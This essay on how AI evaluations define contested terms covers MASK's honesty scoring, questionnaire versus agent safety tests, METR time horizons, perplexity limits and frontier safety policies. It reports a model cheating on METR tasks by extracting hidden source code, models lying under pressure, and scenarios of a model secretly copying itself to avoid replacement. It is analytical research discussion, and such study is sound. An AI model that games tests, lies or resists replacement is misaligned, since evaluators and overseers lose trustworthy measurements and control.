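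Other properties also had little evidence behind them. The two studies of autonomous replication disagreed, so its verdict was "speculative". Strategic deception had the most assessments, seven, and was rated "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues admit that their labels lose information, since a striking result from an artificial set-up can get the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing. They describe their rules as a way of making decisions that others can inspect and vary, not as a validated instrument. That is sensible, but it means that anyone who quotes the verdict on situational awareness should also say how strict the scoring was.

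### Saying, believing and doing

A common problem with defining "deception" by a test is that a false statement is not always a lie. On TruthfulQA, a model that repeats a misconception it has learned gets the same score as one that has the right answer and conceals it.

The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, scores these cases differently. Evaluators first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it treats as true. They then raise the same matter in a situation that pressures it to say something else, such as by giving it the job of defending a company. A statement that contradicts the model's own neutral answer counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score measures whether the neutral answer was correct.

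A model that answers "Sydney" whenever anyone asks for the capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest. If another model answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but "Sydney" when a client would prefer that, it has lied, even though it counts as accurate. In the original MASK study, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A benchmark that rewarded true statements would therefore have shown an improvement that the honesty benchmark did not.

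MASK's definition is closer to what people mean by lying, but a model's answer to a neutral question may not reflect a stable belief. It is also debatable whether a model has deceived anyone when a user tells it to play a dishonest spokesman, since the user knows it is playing a role.

Many tests of safety and ethics describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, rather than placing the model in that situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how AI agents behave. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information and carries out the actions it chooses.

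In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions. A model can answer correctly just by knowing which answer people approve of.

To treat such answers as evidence of safety, evaluators must assume that the same model would behave consistently with them in a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly dispute the first assumption. They compare two ways a model might learn that its developer is about to replace it. A questionnaire states that the replacement will happen tomorrow, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself and asks whether it will. An agent at work would see chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, some files and a cheerful email about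 an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nothing would suggest copying itself.

Answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes the information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their argument is preliminary and that the question is empirical. However, the same network answers the questionnaire and controls the agent, so it would be surprising if its answers had no connection to the agent's behaviour.

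Psychologists can check a questionnaire on extraversion against how outgoing people are in daily life. AI researchers could similarly give the same models a questionnaire and a set of realistic agent tasks, then see whether both rank the models similarly. Until researchers have shown such agreement, it is safer to describe the questionnaires as tests of whether models can predict people's moral judgements. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young do not object to that reading.

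### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI capability. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given chance of success, where length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent takes. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method is to fit a curve to each agent's results. If p is the agent's chance of success on tasks that take a person time t, the curve is

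ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t.

Here α reflects how capable the agent is overall, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. To find the horizon at success rate q, one sets p equal to q and solves for t:

t<sub>q</sub> = 2<sup>(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β</sup>.

The logarithm of q / (1 − q) is zero at 50 percent and ln 4, or about 1.39, at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon is therefore 2<sup>1.39/β</sup> times as long as the 80 percent horizon. If all agents had the same β, changing the success rate would change every horizon by the same factor. Rankings can therefore reverse only if some agents' curves are steeper than others'.

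In the summer of 2025, the ranking of leading models depended on the success rate used to define the time horizon. Figures collected by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* put Grok 4 ahead of o3 at 50 percent, with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80 percent, Grok 4 fell behind o3 and Claude Opus 4, which tied for the lead at 20 minutes. Some such reversals may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that curves with one shared slope (β) predicted unseen results better than curves with separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

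The two horizons can also be far apart. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. Which one matters depends on the use. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can retry may need only a low one.

Even when the success rate is fixed at 50%, the result is easy to misread as a 50% chance of success on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

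METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at a 50 percent success rate, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

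The best current figures for the 80 percent horizon are indirect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on real work inside two companies. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the METR-based estimates must be about nine and six hours, respectively.

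OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration* (2026). The upper half of the table shows how often OpenAI's coding agents completed research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The lower half shows the time horizons that result from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two figures, with the bands treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

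| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Over the same seven months, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.3. These estimates are rough because they come from a curve through two points and 80 percent lies well outside the range of the data, though the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Faisal reports. METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates on its own tasks. On OpenAI's real work, however, someone could describe progress as fast or slow by choosing the success rate.

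### What counts as success

Much of the gap between METR's horizons and the companies' comes from how each defines a task and success. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with results that a program can check. OpenAI's tasks are assignments from its researchers, and an agent fails if a person has to step in. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In its latest update, METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use, but none was good enough, according to Faisal.

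Cheating raises a similar problem. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 percent if evaluators leave those tasks out. Evaluators measuring skill at the intended task would naturally count cheating as failure, though a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. If the aim is to measure danger, cheating by finding a hidden answer may itself be worrying.

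METR also usually measures a task's length using only the times of people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all tasks take people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same.

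However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they do dispute that the same multiple always means the same amount of progress.

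Very long horizons are uncertain under any definition. After METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, down from 14.5, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Scoring under both definitions

Statistics agencies that change a definition usually score the same cases under the old and new versions for a time and publish how the results are related, so that older and newer figures can still be compared. When the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999, its National Center for Health Statistics coded deaths from 1996 both ways. About 30 percent fewer deaths were attributed to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules, so anyone comparing 1998 with 1999 could multiply the older figure by 0.7 before looking for a real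 change. Similarly, when the College Board reset the scale of the SAT, a US university entrance test, in the 1990s, it published tables for converting old scores into new ones.

AI evaluators can compare an old test with a new one more easily than most testers, because they can give the same model both without the first affecting its results on the second. Artificial Analysis published models' net scores on the old and new versions of its benchmark side by side. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

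Scoring the same models on both old and new tasks can also show that a supposed trend was weak. On METR's old tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5 minutes and the November 2023 version had 9 minutes, which looks like rapid progress. On the new tasks, both have a horizon of 4 minutes. These horizons are so short and uncertain that the earlier gain may not have been real.

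A conversion table works well when a change of definition only raises or lowers scores, but no table can convert scores if the definitions rank models differently. If a model answers 12 percent of all questions wrongly, its hallucination rate under Artificial Analysis's definition could be anywhere from 12 percent (if it declines the rest) to 100 percent (if it gets the rest right). Evaluators can solve this by publishing how many answers were right, wrong, partial and declined, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

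Conversions between definitions also go out of date. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80 percent horizon. Applying that ratio to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have given an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, but METR's estimate was barely over an hour. A company that changes the measure used for a policy threshold should recalculate the conversion with recent models. Otherwise it may unintentionally loosen or tighten the policy.

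METR could not re-estimate some older models because their developers had withdrawn them. If evaluators save each model's full answers, they can later apply a new definition of hallucination, lying or cheating to models that are no longer available, but saved answers don't help when the new definition requires new tasks.

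## Dropping the term or leaving it undefined

Because changing a definition can reverse a ranking or a verdict, evaluators might prefer not to define their terms at all. They could stop using terms such as "dangerous capability" and report only each test's result. Or they could keep the terms, leave them undefined and argue case by case about whether they apply to a model. These were the eliminativist and conservationist positions in the debate about race.

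### Reporting only the results

Umbrella terms can combine harms that have little in common. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, show how much a combined score can hide. They took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on four kinds of request, and multiplied the share of each kind it did not refuse by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table applies their formula.

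| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests answered, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows, which do not follow from their own formula.)

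If someone used the average refusal rate, about 90 percent, as the model's safety score, readers would not see that the model answers an estimated 800 requests for sexual content for every one about self-harm. The estimate is rough because real users may word their requests differently from a benchmark, and it doesn't account for severity. One reply that encourages suicide may matter more than thousands of sexual ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. If a report gave the four results separately, readers could weigh them for themselves.

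Words from human life also carry assumptions about motives. Olteanu and colleagues describe an extreme example of a bad assumption in research that tries to predict criminality or sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Such research assumes that people's looks reveal their character, and if that is false, better statistics cannot make the research valid. An eliminativist would say that a test of "deception" similarly assumes that a model's output reveals a motive behind it. The comparison is unfair to the better tests, since MASK at least checks a model's answers when it is not under pressure to answer differently. But it explains why better scoring may not answer the objection.

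Olteanu and colleagues also warn that ambiguous claims can affect later research. Suppose one paper reports that a model "deceives" people, based on forty role-playing prompts, and another cites it to justify studying how to control deceptive models. Readers of the second paper may never learn what the evidence was.

Yu and colleagues recommend the more modest terms "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of "probability", because benchmarks measure resistance to particular prompts and people often describe the result as safety in general. An eliminativist would go further and replace the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities with the statement that, with certain tools and a budget of 50 million tokens, it found no working exploit for any of 20 named programs in 15 attempts at each. Other evaluators can check that statement, and it stays true however people later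 define "dangerous".

### One number instead of a comparison

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurable quantity to stand in for a comparison between the abilities of machines and people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But people disagree about how to compare a machine's abilities with a person's. For example, pocket calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for fifty years, and nobody wants to limit them.

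Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a yardstick (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), the same measure that Stewart and colleagues used for their HarmBench predictions, but here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, which means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

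A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. In a passage that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

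This proposal is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers first. Any list of dangerous capabilities contains only those someone has thought of, and 81 percent of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for known risks.

Manheim points out that loss per token is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.50. Only the second model would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Several OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that companies could easily adjust for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score. The companies would also need a shared set of texts that none of them had used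 in training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious problems on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the index, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

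OpenAI's own data show the same gap. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. He welcomes perplexity as one measure among several.

Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily evade a limit by training a model to have a worse loss without making it weaker. For example, lowering the probability of a model's top-ranked token from 80 percent to 60 raises the loss whenever that token is correct, but the token is still ranked first. Manheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy, though he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

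Even if no company cheated, a limit that covered only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage because models may learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

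Halving the speed would still give people more time to prepare, so perplexity may be worth tracking and even limiting. But it is a poor substitute for the comparison Altman and Brockman care about. Yu and colleagues note that perplexity measures how well a model fits particular sequences of text and does not directly estimate the risk of harm in use. Nobody yet knows which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.69, or therefore what a limit there would prevent.

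Both companies' scientists still rely on disputed terms. Pachocki's limits would last until developers understand AI behaviour well enough, and someone has to define "well enough". Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has already revised its definition of this speed-up several times.

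### Why policies need the word

A regulator who received 200 narrow test results, none labelled "dangerous", would still have to decide which ones matter and what to do about them. In doing so, the regulator would define "dangerous capability" without using the phrase, and others would find that definition harder to notice and criticise.

Legislators need broad terms for the same reason. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI systems that pose "systemic risks". Legislators could not have written those duties as a list of test results, because they did not know which tests would exist a few years later. Glasgow's presumption in favour of talk that justice and well-being require applies here too, though for the more practical reason that officials need a term to attach duties to.

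A broad term also helps people notice what evaluators have not tested. Someone who asks whether a model has any dangerous capabilities may learn that the evaluators tested for only four, while someone who sees only those four results may never think to ask about others.

Dropping a category without explanation can also leave readers uninformed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. The policy gives no reason. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a reader of the policy cannot tell whether the company concluded this or chose to concentrate on other things.

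Still, the eliminativists are right that test reports don't need the term. An evaluator who runs a virology quiz can report the score without calling it a dangerous capability. The term is more useful in a policy or a risk assessment, where someone has to defend each step of the argument from the results to a decision.

### Concepts that people go on disputing

Conservationists can appeal to the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 argument that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that competent speakers will dispute their correct use indefinitely without any of them being confused. Democracy is a standard example. Calling a country democratic usually praises it as well as describing it. The concept has several parts, such as free elections, equality and participation, and people disagree about which matters most. Its use can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others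 use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie also required that the rivals all claim to carry on the same original achievement, or exemplar. Otherwise they might be using one word for two different things. He thought competition between them could help sustain and develop that achievement. On this view, anyone who imposes a definition takes one side in a dispute about values and makes the choice look technical.

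In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies Gallie's idea to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Prominent definitions of AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind ranks systems by how well and how broadly they perform, and has placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". A group of 33 researchers used a psychological theory of human intelligence and found that models were strong where knowledge helps but very weak at storing long-term memories. François Chollet uses the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

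Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological profile or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and accepts that other people need to repeat it.

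Some of these verdicts may already be out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones predicts only that evidence about capabilities will not settle the dispute by itself. That could still be right, because someone who thinks AGI means replacing workers can accept the new score without agreeing that the model is AGI.

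"Dangerous capability" partly fits Gallie's description. "Dangerous" expresses a value judgment, and the list of possible harms is open. The term also has something like an exemplar, since nearly everyone would include the ability to help a novice make a pandemic virus. But many disagreements about the term are easier to resolve than Gallie's idea suggests. If one person compares a model with the tools of 2023 and another compares it with its competitors, they may agree completely once they state their baselines. People would still disagree about how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit. Leaving the whole term undefined would protect that debate but leave unanswered several questions that evaluators can settle.

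Aguilera Briones does not recommend leaving "AGI" undefined either. Whoever sets the working definition decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect share prices, regulation and contracts. Aguilera Briones therefore wants an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it and whether outsiders can verify that certification. These questions are also worth asking about an undefined term, because someone still decides when to apply it.

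### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, and police can easily enforce it. But it allows 49 in thick fog and forbids 55 on an empty road at noon. Lawmakers must know the dangers beforehand to write a good rule, whereas a judge applying a standard can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw. Standards therefore suit situations that are new, rare or varied, and many of the threats that safety policies cover are all three.

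Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards in stages, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each listing the controls that models of a given capability would require. In October 2024 the company replaced its reliance on tests chosen in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

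In the same revision, Anthropic removed some numbers, including the 1 percent of compute it had given as a figure for elicitation. It replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make. One percent might be far too little to imitate a well-funded state and more than enough to imitate a lone amateur. The new requirement can cover both, but outsiders can no longer check compliance with simple arithmetic.

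In February 2026 Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, an approach it had found "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic gave the "zone of ambiguity" around its old thresholds as one reason for the rewrite.

Williams and Freund give another reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The new policy weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because it still attaches some consequences to its thresholds.

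Anthropic acknowledges the main drawback of standards. Its policy concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a risk assessment good.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic risk"

Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls the phrase's "plain meaning". In a footnote, Anthropic says it has in mind the worst harms that advanced AI could do, such as threatening humanity's survival or causing a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It adds that it deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents.

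SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is much more specific. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

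Each meaning covers cases that the other does not. If an unsupervised AI agent did $2 billion of damage to one company's property in a cyberattack, the risk of that attack would meet California's definition, but few people would say the attack had destabilised global systems. AI systems might also weaken banks and governments over several years through thousands of small failures. This could be a catastrophe in the plain sense, but the law would not cover it if no single incident was large enough.

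Each wording suits its purpose fairly well. A state that fines companies has to tell them in advance what the law covers, and a court can count deaths and dollars. A company deciding what to worry about should not ignore a slow disaster just because it involves no single large incident. But Anthropic must use "catastrophic risk" in two senses, so anyone who hears that it considers this risk low has to ask which sense it means.

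The plain meaning can also be unclear. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons refers to "catastrophic damages", but reasonable people could disagree about whether a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

### Who judges the argument

An undefined term can let a company judge its own conduct, and many safety policies allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

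The policies also leave companies free to decide what to do at important moments. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development, and a promise to consider something is hard to violate. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, but SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

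These scores do not show that fixed numbers would work better. They rate what the policies promise, not what companies do, and the criteria favour measurable limits, so a policy with open standards loses marks. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes defining tolerances and thresholds. The industry therefore has few good examples of quantified limits to copy, which gives some support to Anthropic's view that the science is not ready for them. Still, explicit limits have an advantage over open terms because outsiders can see when a company loosens a limit.

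Conservationists can reply that standards work in law because a judge, not the driver, decides what speed was safe and publishes reasons that later courts can follow. Outside reviewers could do something similar for AI, and Anthropic itself says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic's policy provides for some independent review. When the company commissions a full external review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in it. They see the whole risk report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's reasoning and redactions. But such a review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report is heavily redacted. Anthropic's own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit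 Trust decide whether those conditions are met. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at other times.

Williams and Freund, writing before that last change, objected that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". They still came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place promises it will not keep, and they value the reports because Anthropic has to explain its reasoning in them.

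METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and read a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. Readers could therefore learn where an informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic and roughly how much they had to take on trust. But METR, unlike a judge, cannot impose its interpretation. Unless a regulator or a contract gives a reviewer's verdict force, a company can publish the criticism and keep using the term as before.

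## Redefining a term without changing the subject

Evaluators who want to keep a disputed term but not leave it undefined have to redefine it, and they should then give readers some reason to think the old name still fits. Philosophers call the work of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". Its best-known method is Rudolf Carnap's "explication", which he described most fully in 1950.

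### Carnap's method

Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. People begin by making clear which use of the old term they have in mind, mainly by giving examples of what it does and does not cover. Only then do they write rules for the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four requirements, all of them matters of degree:

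- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters.
- Exactness: the new concept has clearer rules of use than the old one.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general laws or to connect their subject with established theories.
- Simplicity: if several candidates do well enough on the other requirements, people should choose the simplest.

One of Carnap's examples is the word "fish", which once clearly covered whales. Biologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one, roughly that of a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales. Carnap accepted the loss of similarity to the everyday concept, which fishmongers can still use, because the new one was more useful in biology.

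The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

Carnap did not think that a vague concept has one correct replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, several can exist side by side for different purposes. He gave two for "confirmation". When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is likely given E, or only that E makes H more likely than it was. If P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and t is a chosen threshold such as 0.9, the two meanings are

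P(H | E) > t and P(H | E) > P(H).

"Confirm" can mean either that evidence makes a hypothesis likely or that it makes the hypothesis more likely than before. A blood test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 percent to 20 percent confirms the disease only in the second sense. Confusing the two senses had produced a paradox in which a few plausible assumptions implied that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that some of these assumptions concern the first sense and others the second.

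"Dangerous" is ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who calls a model dangerous may mean that a disaster is too likely when the model is in use, or that the model makes a disaster more likely than it would otherwise be. Anyone who defines the term exactly has to choose between these meanings or give each its own name.

### Does the new definition answer the old question?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that people who replace an everyday concept with a scientific one "change the subject" instead of solving the problem they started with.

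Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, illustrates the worry with an imaginary philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. She starts by using "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise. During her research she decides that the phrase should instead mean being the sole source of one's actions, and she concludes that free will and determinism are compatible. A critic can reply that she has answered a different question, and that we still don't know whether determinism leaves people able to do otherwise.

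Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because everyday language is vague. Such a problem may vanish when it is stated more precisely, and then nothing is lost by giving up the original wording. This reply works well for confirmation, where the paradox did come from an ambiguity, but it helps less when the original question was already clear. A minister who asks whether a new AI model could help somebody start an epidemic is asking a clear question, and a score on a virology quiz doesn't answer it.

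Strawson also saw a difficulty in showing that an explication is good. People have to compare the new concept with the old one, which seems to require an exact grasp of the old one. But people who already have that would seem not to need a new concept. Carnap's first step suggests an answer. People can agree on many examples of a concept without being able to define it, and those examples are enough for a comparison. Astronomers, for instance, agreed that Jupiter was a planet long before they formally defined "planet" in 2006.

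### What keeps a topic the same

One reply to Strawson's objection is that a concept stays the same as long as it serves the same purpose. W. V. Quine had given a clear example in 1960. Mathematicians use ordered pairs, written (x, y), in which the order matters. They need only that (x, y) and (z, w) be the same pair exactly when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Hardly anyone thinks of a pair this way, but the definition meets the requirement, so it can do everything mathematicians want. Quine held that a troublesome expression may still serve "certain purposes that are not to be abandoned", and that a good replacement serves them by other means.

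Few words have a purpose that can be stated in one line. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, extends the idea to social concepts. She says people can improve a concept by better understanding what it already covers, as when they learn that poverty takes different forms depending on age or place, or by changing what it covers. She thinks a concept can survive the second kind of change too, and points out that scientists have redefined the metre at least six times since 1798. Some redefinitions changed its length slightly, but it still makes sense to say the concept stayed the same, because people kept adjusting it to serve as a stable and practical unit.

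Her main example is marriage. If the word once covered only heterosexual couples and now also covers same-sex couples, it can still count as the same concept if it plays the same part in how a society organises intimacy, households and the care of children. She presents this as a coherent possibility, not as settled history. On her account, a concept's function is always relative to some system that people want to explain or repair, much as bees are pollinators in growing corn and producers in making honey.

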